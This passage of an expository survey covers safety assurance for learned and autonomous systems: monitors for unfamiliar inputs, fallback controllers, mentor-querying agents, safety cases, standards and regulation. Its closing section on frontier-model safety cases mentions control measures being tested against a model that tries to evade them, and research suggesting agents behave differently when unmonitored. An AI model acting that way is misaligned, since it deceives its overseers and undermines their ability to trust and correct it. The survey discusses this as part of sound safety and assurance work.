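The proposal partly answers this by allowing many world models at once and by asking for models that, where feasible, include more possibilities than can really occur. For example, the parcel robot's model could let any forklift turn in any direction at any moment, so that nobody has to predict what drivers will do. But a model that allows too much makes every useful action look unsafe, and the robot would never cross the aisle. The central open question is whether models can be broad enough to trust and still narrow enough to permit useful work.

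Writing the specification is also difficult, as the car at the red light shows. A specification that leaves out something people value permits damage to it, just as an incomplete objective does. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm and causation are hard to define in general, and suggest using definitions suited to a particular use or combining several specifications. This works well for aircraft, where a minimum distance captures most of what matters, but it is much less clear what the equivalent would be for a general-purpose assistant.

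Another objection is that formal methods do not scale. Lee and colleagues observe that people who apply them often have to simplify the system or check only part of it. AI may help with this by producing better verifiers, though these would not supply the world model. Two researchers used Anthropic's Claude Code to build a verifier called Vibecheck in two months, and it came second in the 2026 competition with no recorded wrong answers.

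Dalrymple and colleagues can fairly reply that tests depend on assumptions too. They give the example of a car that has driven a million miles safely. That record may no longer predict its safety if other drivers become more aggressive around driverless cars. A formal guarantee at least requires developers to write such assumptions down, so that others can challenge them before an accident and check them afterwards. The list would be manageable for a drone that flies alone over a fenced field, but for an agent that can email anyone, it would have to include how the recipients might respond.

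## Detecting unfamiliar conditions during operation

Proofs and test results apply only while their assumptions hold. A runtime monitor can check whether conditions have changed, but an alarm is useful only if the system can then respond safely, either by switching to a simpler controller or by asking a person for help.

### Scoring unfamiliarity

A monitor for unfamiliar inputs gives each input a score and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection.

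One common score is the Mahalanobis distance. Engineers record normal operation and calculate the average of the measurements, $\mu$, and their covariance matrix, $\Sigma$, which describes how much each measurement varies and which ones rise and fall together. The score of a new input $x$ is

$$z = (x-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

Suppose the parcel robot's monitor uses motor current and wheel speed, both measured in standard deviations from their averages, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are 2 above average, the score is 4.2. If the current is 2 above average and the speed 2 below, the score is 80. Neither reading is unusual by itself, but a high current at low speed is very rare in normal operation and may mean that a wheel is stuck.

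A monitor can also use the system's own confidence. A classifier gives each possible label a probability, and the monitor raises an alarm when the highest one, $\max_c p(y=c \mid x)$, is low. This requires little extra computation because the network already calculates these probabilities.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither score measures whether an input comes from a new distribution. A network learns features that separate its training classes, and those features may not separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. The researchers trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance, calculated from the network's internal features, detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance, because the network represented dogs much as it represented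 cats.

Low confidence may only mean that a familiar image is ambiguous, and a network can be highly confident about an unfamiliar one. Li and colleagues tested confidence-based scores on 14 image classifiers, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, the scores missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images. *TRIM* (2026) points out that when a system overlooks an object entirely, there may be no detection whose confidence a monitor could check.

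Training a network to give low-confidence predictions on a collection of unfamiliar images improved detection in most of Li and colleagues' tests. But it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images, which the network should have handled. An alarm is not always the right response to a change. For example, if the robot's fragility detector works well on white boxes, stopping for each one only causes delay.

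### Missed cases and false alarms

A more sensitive threshold catches more real changes but raises more false alarms. The number of false alarms depends heavily on how often the monitor checks. At ten checks per second, the parcel robot's monitor makes 36,000 checks an hour, so a false alarm rate of 0.1% produces 36 an hour. Limiting them to one an hour requires a rate below 0.003%, and a threshold that strict may miss most real changes.

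*BATON* (2026) shows how many events a model can miss when false alarms are limited. It tests models that predict when a driver will take over from an automated driving system. With one false alarm allowed per hour of driving, the best model predicted only 28% of takeovers. Drivers also take over for reasons unrelated to unfamiliar conditions, so this figure is only a rough guide to how well a monitor would detect such conditions.

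*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tested monitors that check whether a driving model's planned path matches its stated reasoning. Of 100 plans, 9 were unsafe. Monitors without lane information flagged 5 or 6 of these and raised false alarms on 28 to 44 of the 91 safe plans. Monitors with lane information flagged more of the unsafe plans, but still raised 18 to 38 false alarms.

### A test with nine kinds of change

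*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compares eight detectors on a policy trained to land a simulated spacecraft. It fits the detectors to 30 normal flights, then tests them on 20 flights for each of nine changes, introduced a third of the way into the flight. The table gives results for seven of the changes, using the detector with the highest AUROC for each.

| Change | Best detector | AUROC | False alarms when catching 95% of changed steps | Average steps until alarm |
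|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | Recent patterns | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Sudden shift in sensor readings | Density | 0.997 | 1% | 0 |
| Engine control sticks | Density | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| All movements become larger | Prediction | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Movements gradually become larger | Prediction | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |
| Sensor readings arrive late | Prediction | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
| Movements become larger only when the main engine fires | Prediction | 0.636 | 88% | 334 (no alarm) |

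The "recent patterns" detector uses statistics from the last few steps, such as the average and trend. The density detector measures how common a reading was in normal flights, and the prediction detector compares the spacecraft's movement with what a learned model predicted for the chosen action. Delayed readings are hard to detect because each one would have been normal a moment earlier.

The last two columns use different thresholds. The prediction detector raised an alarm only when a score exceeded the highest score in a set of normal data reserved for setting the threshold. This avoids most false alarms but delays the real ones. When all movements became larger, the recent-patterns detector had a slightly lower AUROC (0.899) than the prediction detector, but raised its alarm after 27 steps instead of 297. Smaller changes were harder to detect. When movements were 2.2 times their usual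 size, the prediction detector could catch 95% of the changed steps with false alarms on 17% of normal steps. The false alarm rate rose to 70% when movements were only 15% larger than usual.

Some detectors can appear to detect a change when their scores would have risen without it. One detector, whose score tended to rise during any flight, had an AUROC of 0.90 when Mittag and colleagues compared scores from before and after a change, but 0.54 when they compared changed and normal flights at the same moments.

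These figures come from one policy in one simple game, but research on image classifiers also suggests that no detector is best for everything. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found that the best detection score depends on the network and on how different the new images are. They used measurements of a trained network's features to predict a shortlist of good scores without any unfamiliar examples. Assuming engineers then pick the best score on the shortlist, this reduced the average shortfall from the best available score by 55% to 80% compared with always using the strongest single score.

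### When detection cannot be learned

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that if familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap, no method that trains only on familiar examples can approach the best possible detector for all unfamiliar inputs as the number of examples grows. The glassmaker's plain brown boxes are an example of overlap, because no score based on the image can separate them from last year's boxes of books.

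Fang and colleagues prove that, even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, standard fully connected neural networks can learn to tell them apart only if the number of possible inputs is finite. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) extend the negative result to detectors of any form, even when the number of examples needed is allowed to vary from case to case. However many examples a detector has, they fit infinitely many boundaries between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

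Garov and Chaudhuri also show that a monitor can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs if every one of them is more than a distance $\tau$ from every familiar input. The monitor accepts whatever lies within $\tau$ of a training example and rejects the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and false alarms become rarer as training examples accumulate. But engineers have to know $\tau$ in advance and find a measure of distance that puts a gap of more than $\tau$ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

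The negative results concern guarantees against every possible change, so they do not rule out a good detector for particular changes, such as noisy sensors. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data are less difficult than the worst case.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one, and limits how often the set leaves out the right answer. It doesn't decide whether an input is familiar.

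For the parcel robot's fragility detector, engineers set aside $n$ labelled parcels that they did not use in training. They score each parcel by one minus the probability that the detector gave to its correct label:

$$s_i = 1 - p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

They then choose an acceptable error rate, $\alpha$, and find the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ when they rank the scores from lowest to highest. This score is the threshold $\hat q$. For a new parcel $x$, the set contains every label that would score no more than $\hat q$:

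$$C(x) = \{\,y : 1 - p(y \mid x) \le \hat q\,\}$$

With 99 parcels and $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If that score is 0.7, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.3. If the detector assigns a parcel a 95% probability of being fragile, the set is {fragile}. If it assigns 60%, the set contains both labels, and the robot can slow down to be safe.

The guarantee is that

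$$P\big(y_{\text{new}} \in C(x_{\text{new}})\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

The guarantee holds however bad the detector is, although a bad detector produces larger, less useful sets. It assumes that the 99 parcels and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new parcel's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

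The guarantee is an average over all parcels and may not hold for each kind. Suppose the set contains the right label for 93% of sturdy parcels but only 33% of fragile ones. If 5% of parcels are fragile, the average is 90%, which meets the guarantee. In December, when 20% are fragile, the average falls to 81%, although the detector works as before. Exchangeability no longer holds, because the December parcels come from a different mix.

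Engineers can prevent this failure by calculating a separate threshold for each label. If only the distribution of inputs changes, and they know how it has changed, they can give more weight to the calibration parcels that resemble the new ones. Another method adjusts the threshold whenever the set is wrong. This can control the error rate in the long run, but only if someone finds out the right answers, and the adjustment may come too late to prevent a rare and serious mistake.

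None of these methods would give advance warning about the glassmaker's boxes. The detector would still confidently label them sturdy, so the robot would get the same small sets as last year. A small set shows that the detector is confident, but not that its guarantee still applies.

### Handing control to a simpler system

The Simplex architecture can prevent some accidents without recognising unfamiliar inputs. It combines a high-performance controller, which may be a learned policy, with a simpler backup controller designed to guarantee safety (*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, 2025). A decision module checks the high-performance controller's proposed actions and switches to the backup if they may be unsafe. Engineers can concentrate on verifying the backup and the decision module. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes this as a way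 to certify advanced controllers that cannot meet current verification standards themselves.

The system has to switch to its backup while the backup can still prevent an accident. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the backup, starting from there, can keep the system within its safety limits indefinitely. A common rule is to switch before the system reaches the edge of the recoverable region, with a margin for how far it can move between checks.

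Suppose the parcel robot has a top speed of 2 metres per second and its backup controller brakes at 1 metre per second squared. To stop before a shelf, it needs

$$\frac{v^2}{2b} = \frac{2^2}{2 \times 1} = 2 \text{ metres}$$

If the decision module checks ten times a second, the robot can travel another 0.2 metres between checks, so the backup should take over when the shelf is 2.2 metres away. On a polished floor where the robot brakes at only 0.8 metres per second squared, it needs 2.5 metres to stop. If the backup takes over at 2.2 metres, the robot hits the shelf at about 0.7 metres per second. The decision module and the backup both worked as designed, but the engineers' figure for braking was wrong.

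Switching safely to a backup controller requires an accurate estimate of the current state, a model of how the backup will perform in current conditions, and limits on what other people and vehicles might do in the meantime. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a system that calculates where a car and its opponents could go next. It switches to the backup if the car's possible positions overlap with an obstacle or with another vehicle's possible positions. This calculation doesn't help if the sensors miss the obstacle. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that the switching rule is limited by how well engineers can describe the states from which the backup can recover.

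In the traditional Simplex design, a backup controller that takes over stays in control permanently, so one false alarm can stop the system from doing useful work. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lets the learned controller take over again and retrains it during operation to make unsafe actions less likely.

Simplex prevents only the dangers that engineers have included in the safety limits. The robot that carries every parcel to the north wall never leaves the recoverable region, so the backup would never take over. Simplex can limit the physical harm from goal misgeneralisation, but it does not correct the goal.

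### Choosing a safe fallback

According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the safe controller often halts the system. A parked parcel robot is usually harmless, so halting is a good minimal-risk condition for it. But a robot that stops in front of a fire exit during an evacuation creates a danger it could have avoided by moving on.

A fallback that is safe in one situation can cause harm in another. Pulling over usually makes a car safer after a crash, but a Cruise car that did so dragged an injured pedestrian. Phan and colleagues used an artificial pancreas, which controls a patient's insulin, as one of their test cases. Withholding insulin protects someone whose blood sugar is too low but can harm someone whose blood sugar is too high.

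Engineers can provide several fallbacks, but the system must then choose the one that suits the situation. It may choose badly if it relies on the same sensors and labels that have just failed. A separate sensor, such as one that detects contact underneath a car, can help. The right choice also depends on how long the system must wait, since a place where a car can safely stop for ten seconds may be dangerous for ten minutes.

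### Policies that ask for help

A system that does not know which action is safe can ask someone who does. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) studies an idealised agent with a mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe. The agent assigns probabilities to many models of the world and selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level, $\beta$. It then picks the policy with the best worst-case result among the selected models. The agent defers to the mentor if the mentor seems likely to do sufficiently better, or if every policy available to the agent has a worst-case value of zero.

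Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while the probability of asking falls to zero. They also prove a limit on unprecedented events. If $E$ is an event that has never happened, such as the parcel robot driving off a loading ramp, the probability that the agent never causes it for the first time is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the probability the agent initially gives the true model of the world. The agent also considers an altered model that matches the true one until $E$ happens, after which all rewards are zero. The number $c_E$ is the altered model's initial probability divided by the true model's. As long as $E$ has not happened, the observations fit both models equally well. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent therefore keeps considering the altered model and avoids $E$, even if nobody has told it that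 $E$ is bad.

The agent may need to be extremely cautious. For example, if $w(\mu)$ is 0.01 and $c_E$ is 0.001, the bound reaches 99% only when $\beta$ is 0.9999999. The agent is as cautious about useful new events as about harmful ones. The proof also assumes that the true model is among those the agent considers, and the calculations are feasible only for very simple sets of models.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace reasoning about every possible world with an assumption about similar situations. At each step, an action has some probability $\mu_t(x, a)$ of avoiding catastrophe in situation $x$. If $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, they assume that

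$$\big|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

This means that if the mentor has shown the agent what to do in situation $x'$, repeating that action in a similar situation $x$ is almost as safe as following the mentor in $x$. $L$ limits how quickly repeating the action can become less safe as the situations grow less alike.

Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks a mentor for help in a shrinking share of situations is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides the situations into many small regions, where knowing the right action in one region does not help the agent choose in another. The agent cannot ask in most of the regions, so it has to guess.

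The result becomes positive if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The agent mostly follows what it has learned, but asks when its intended action differs from everything the mentor did in similar situations. As the number of steps, $T$, grows, the extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps with questions both approach zero. Apart from constants and logarithms, the bounds on the extra risk and the number of questions are

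$$T^{-1/(2n+1)} \quad \text{and} \quad T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$$

where $n$ is the number of measurements that describe a situation. With one measurement and a million steps, these formulas give an extra risk of 0.01 and 100,000 questions. With ten measurements, they give 0.52 and about 720,000. The omitted constants matter, so these are not forecasts, but they show how slowly the guarantee can take effect when situations are complex.

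A robot can avoid catastrophe by never moving, so Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to agents that must also earn reward where some mistakes are permanent. In their example, an agent has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. No agent can tell which is which without help or prior knowledge. They prove that, with a mentor and the assumption about similar situations, an agent's average reward can approach the mentor's while its questions become rare.

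All these guarantees depend on how good the mentor is, and those of Plaut and colleagues also depend on how the agent measures similarity. The robot would not detect any reason to ask about the glassmaker's boxes.

### When many systems ask at once

The theorems also assume that the mentor answers immediately. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) examines agents that have to wait for human answers but can search for the answers themselves before asking. A successful search avoids the penalties for the person's answer and the expected wait. If these are 2 and 10 units and a search has a 20% chance of success, one search saves 2.4 units on average. If the penalty for the expected wait is 60, a search saves 12.4. Agents should therefore search longer when people are busy. This approach suits office tasks better than traffic, where a car may block the road while it works out what to do.

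Waits for an operator can also lengthen suddenly, as they did for Waymo in the San Francisco power cut. Suppose a fleet's operators can answer 40 requests a minute and usually receive 10. If a city-wide event brings 60 a minute, the backlog reaches 600 requests after half an hour, and a car that asks for help then waits 15 minutes. If requests then fall back to 10 a minute, clearing the backlog still takes another 20 minutes.

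A low average rate of questions does not prevent this. Each car could send fewer questions over the years, as the theorems imply, and the whole fleet could still send them in the same minute. To keep up, the company would have to cut requests by a third during the event or employ 50% more operators. One answer could also serve many cars if their questions have the same cause, though a wrong answer would then affect all of them. Otherwise, each car needs a fallback that stays safe for at least 15 minutes, and longer if the event continues.

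## Assurance cases, standards and legal requirements

An assurance case, which engineers usually call a safety case, combines separate pieces of evidence into an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer preparing to put a car or a weapon into service usually has test results, operating records and perhaps a few proofs, each of which supports a different, limited conclusion.

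A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the parcel robot stops before it hits a shelf". The evidence might be a report of 1,000 braking tests on dry concrete. The argument explains why the tests support the claim, and here it must state the assumption that the warehouse floor is dry concrete or gives the same grip. Otherwise, the report would look just as convincing for a building with polished floors. Engineers divide a broad claim into narrower ones until they can support each with evidence, and often draw the result as a tree.

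### A closed lane on a freeway

Suppose a company wants to carry passengers on freeways in driverless cars. It first defines the operational design domain, for example the freeways around one city, at up to 65 mph, by day or night, but not in snow or floods. The company claims safety only within this domain. A smaller domain makes the claim easier to support but the service less useful.

The company could exclude closed lanes from the domain, but road crews can close a lane while the cars are on the freeway, so the company still needs a claim about what the cars do when they reach one. Suppose it claims that the cars enter a closed lane at most once in 10,000 encounters, and that entering one is unlikely to hurt anyone.

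| Claim | Evidence needed | Assumption that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Cars have information about planned closures before they arrive | Comparison of the company's maps with road agencies' records and with closures found on the road | Agencies report closures accurately and on time |
| Cars recognise the cones and signs that close a lane | Tests on recordings from places and nights not used in training, and track tests with unusual layouts | The layouts tested resemble those that crews use |
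| Cars stay out of a lane they recognise as closed, even when avoiding another hazard | Simulations and track tests in which the two aims conflict | The simulator includes the conflicts that occur on real roads |
| A car that enters anyway slows down and reaches a safe place to wait | Track tests and response times for remote staff | Few cars need help at once |
| Entries are rarer than 1 in 10,000 encounters | Counts of entries and encounters, first with safety drivers aboard | Later software and roads resemble those in the count |

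The company could easily forget the claim about avoiding another hazard, because a test of the perception software alone would never examine it.

Suppose one car drives between two cones to get away from a stopped truck. The claim about the rate could still be true, but the company now needs about 47,000 encounters to support it at 95% confidence, rather than the 30,000 that would have been enough if no car had entered a closed lane. The event also shows that another claim in the case is false. If the car had recognised the closure, this is the claim that cars stay out of such lanes. Otherwise it is the claim about recognition, at least for that layout. The company also has to find out why its tests missed the problem, because other claims may rely on the same simulator. Until it has new evidence, it should narrow the domain in which the cars operate.

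Waymo's construction zone recall followed a similar course. The company told NHTSA in its filing that its field safety committee met and restricted freeway driving the day after seven cars entered closed lanes. A more senior safety board asked for further information on 1 June and decided on a recall a week later. The filing joins the possible causes with "and/or", so outsiders cannot tell which claim in an assurance case like this one had failed.

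### Building a case for a learned component

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a University of York method for producing the part of a safety case that concerns a machine-learning component. Engineers carry out its six stages alongside development and repeat a stage when a later one reveals a problem.

Engineers start with scoping, where they decide which of the whole system's safety requirements the component must meet. In a car, for example, the component might have to locate pedestrians correctly from 50 metres before a crossing. In the requirements stage, they turn this into something measurable, such as locating each pedestrian to within 5 pixels of the true position across a defined range of lighting. Accuracy alone is a poor requirement because some errors are more dangerous than others,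 as when a 40 mph sign is read as 70 mph rather than 30 mph.

In the data management stage, developers then set requirements for the data's relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the training data came from male patients. In the model learning stage, developers train several candidates, record their reasons for each design decision, and choose one candidate using test data kept out of training.

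Verification must be done by people sufficiently independent of the developers, using a separate set of data that the developers have not seen. It can include formal proofs, but someone has to show that the proved property matters in use. For example, a proof that small changes to pixel values never alter the component's output gives little information about how it performs in rain. In the deployment stage, engineers test the component inside the whole system and set up monitoring of the assumptions behind the assurance case. If they have assured a pedestrian detector only for daylight, the car should measure the light and hand control to a human driver when it gets too dark, or respond in another way if it has no driver.

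AMLAS assumes that the system's safety requirements are correct and leaves their justification to the wider safety case. If those requirements omit something important, a component can pass all six stages and still be unsafe. Hawkins and colleagues also require evidence that the test environment adequately represents the real one, but they do not develop this part of the argument, which is the part most exposed to distribution shift.

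The method was written mainly for systems that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to policies that generate their own data by acting. It replaces the three datasets with plans for training, testing and verification. Its example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and limiting its time in eight unsafe zones.

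| Requirement | Developers' test, 1,000 runs | Verifiers' general test, 500 runs | Verifiers' test starting near the obstacle, 250 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal before energy runs out in at least 60% of runs | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 on average | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Hit the obstacle in no more than 10% of runs | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

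The vehicle passed the general tests but missed two requirements when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues recommend returning to the planning stage. The targeted test revealed a weakness that was harder to see in results from random starting positions.

The passes are less certain than they appear. With 1,000 runs, the 60.2% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so it does not establish a success rate of at least 60%. The limit of 20 steps applies to each mission, but the reported 15.9 is an average, so many missions could have taken more than 20. The paper's printed formulas for model checking also swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so as written they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The reported results show that the team checked the intended properties, but a verification program would have accepted the printed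 formulas without reporting an error.

### Standards for road vehicles

The main functional safety standard for cars, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor. A driverless car can also cause harm when every part works as designed. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448, covers hazards caused by inadequate specification or inadequate performance. These two causes correspond roughly to misspecified objectives and capability failures. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether the developer has identified them and whether they lead to a hazard.

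| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A standard lane closure that the car handles | Cones on a wet road at night, which engineers have found the car often misses |
| Unknown | A layout nobody considered, which the car happens to handle | A layout nobody considered, which the car drives into |

Developers try to shrink both hazardous groups. They can redesign the car to handle known hazards or exclude those hazards from the operational design domain. They look for unknown hazards in simulation and by driving in varied conditions. They can never list all the hazards they haven't found, so they have to estimate what remains from how rarely new ones turn up. A scenario counts as unknown if the developer's analysis hasn't identified it, even if every local driver has met it.

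The 2022 edition is still current. ISO's revision was at the working-draft stage in July 2026.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends these two standards to AI components. It covers how to derive their safety requirements, choose data, analyse errors, build the assurance argument and monitor the components in use. UL 4600, a US standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, covers the whole autonomous vehicle and requires a safety case for it. It lists topics that the case has to address, including maintenance and the behaviour of vulnerable road users, and calls for independent assessment, but it sets no pass mark or fixed number of test miles. The lists make it harder to forget a topic, but a developer can still address every topic with weak evidence.

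Developers can combine these approaches. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete safety case for a learned component that brakes for pedestrians. The case uses ISO 21448 together with the 34 items of evidence that AMLAS calls for, which is a lot of documentation for a component with such a narrow function.

### The robustness duty in the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, especially those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. The article mentions backup systems and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this.

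The duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, credit and law enforcement. For AI built into products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars or aircraft, which have their own EU rules.

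Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act treats robustness too narrowly for software agents. Accuracy requires a standard of correctness, which many of these agents' tasks lack. For example, there is no single right way for an agent to balance competing aims when it allocates scarce housing assistance. Robustness suits such tasks better than accuracy does, but the Act describes it mainly as resistance to technical faults. For systems that keep learning, the Act focuses on biased outputs that feed back into later decisions. This description largely leaves out agents that pursue a goal by unintended means or whose objectives change.

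One of their examples is an agent that ran a vending machine. It did much better in Anthropic's offices after the company improved the models and added a second agent as a supervisor. At the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish, because its new customers were good at persuading it. No part of the system had broken down, so a backup would not have helped.

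The criticism applies more to the Act's examples than to the duty. The words "errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the environment are broad, and a recital also mentions unexpected situations. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that regulators might read the article to cover failures among interacting agents. But a provider that installs a backup and a shutdown mechanism could reasonably claim to have done what the article describes.

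Article 9 partly fills the gap by requiring providers to manage risks throughout a system's life, but it covers only risks they can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The companies that deploy an agent decide which tools and permissions it gets, yet their main duties concerning its performance are to monitor it and keep logs. Many agents may fall outside these rules because the Act classifies systems largely by intended use. Draft guidelines from May 2026 would make the rules harder to avoid. To avoid them, a provider of a general-purpose system would have to exclude high-risk uses consistently in its instructions, contracts and terms, and a bare disclaimer would not be enough.

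### Weapons and aircraft

US policy on autonomous weapons is more explicit about realistic testing. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) covers these weapons from design to use in combat. Testers have to show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or get input from an operator. Later changes to the system require new tests. An earlier version of the directive, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, lists jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations among the possible causes of failure.

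The Air Force's target-recognition trial showed how much the word "realistic" matters. Real adversaries will also invent countermeasures that no tester has tried.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this is the directive's first fixed revision schedule. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The deadline passed in early September, but as of early December the January 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version.

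The memorandum defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". This is much broader than the definition in AMLAS, where a robust model copes with inputs that differ from its training data but resemble them. It is also broader than the scope of a driverless car's safety case, which covers only the operational design domain and the car's response on reaching its edge. No test programme can cover every condition outside the intended ones, and the memorandum does not specify what level of performance is enough.

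European aviation guidance addresses machine learning that operates within defined conditions. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes the first usable guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) as covering machine learning that assists a person. A second issue in 2024 added systems that work in a team with people. EASA asks applicants to define the operational design domain of the learned component itself, show that the training data cover it, and monitor whether inputs stay inside it. In November 2025 the agency proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, a step towards formally including this guidance in aviation rules. The AI Act affects aircraft mainly through the EU's general regulation on aviation, which the July 2026 legislation also amended, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

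### Objections to assurance cases

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She recommends that analysts instead try to show how a system could be unsafe.

The best-known example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006, the year after the case was finished, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They treated the work as paperwork and missed the hazard that probably caused the fire.

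Defenders of assurance cases answer that independent reviewers can correct this bias, and AMLAS withholds its verification data from developers for a similar reason. But the Nimrod case had an independent adviser, and the inquiry criticised the adviser for approving the work without proper scrutiny. A more demanding remedy is to write counter-arguments into the case. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, in *Assurance 2.0*, call these defeaters and ask developers to record each one with the reason for rejecting it. In the freeway case, one defeater would be that crews sometimes space cones more widely than in any training image. This gives reviewers something specific to check, though someone still has to think of the defeater.

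Another objection is that nobody can calculate how much confidence a case deserves. Suppose the freeway argument needs all five of its claims and the company is 95% confident in each. Its confidence in the whole could then be as low as

$$1 - 5 \times 0.05 = 0.75$$

or about 0.77 if the claims are independent. Except for the claim about the rate, the 95% figures would themselves be little more than judgement. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA (2017) examined proposed methods for calculating confidence in such arguments and showed that they can produce implausible results. A case can still show where the doubts are without putting a number on them. That helps engineers decide what to test next, but a regulator who has to compare the risk with a numerical limit needs statistical evidence as well.

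The most difficult objection is that a case can only address hazards its writers have considered. UL 4600 deals with this by keeping the case open after deployment, using safety performance indicators that each tie a claim to a measurement with a threshold. In the freeway example, the company could count how often cars brake late for cones and how often they enter closed lanes. If a count crosses its threshold, the claim no longer holds, and the company has to repair the case or restrict the cars. Such indicators can reveal problems that crash statistics miss. They may also react to a hazard nobody foresaw, provided it changes one of the measurements before it causes serious harm.

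### Safety cases for frontier AI models

A general-purpose AI model has no operational design domain as definite as a list of freeways, because its users decide what to ask and which tools to connect. Safety cases for the most capable models, called frontier models, therefore tend to make narrower claims, for example that a model will not enable a particular kind of catastrophe. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguish four arguments for such a claim:

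- the model is not capable of causing the catastrophe
- control measures would prevent it
- the model is trustworthy enough not to cause it
- credible AI advisers judge the model to be safe

An argument that a model is unable to cause harm is the easiest to test, but it no longer holds once models become capable enough. Control measures include monitors and limits on access, and they have to be tested against a model that tries to get around them. An argument from trustworthiness depends on good behaviour in tests carrying over to real use. Test results alone cannot establish this if several different goals would produce the same good behaviour. Gardhouse and colleagues also cite research indicating that agents can follow instructions when they expect to be monitored and behave differently when they do not. Relying on AI advisers raises the same problem, because the advisers' trustworthiness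 must also be established.

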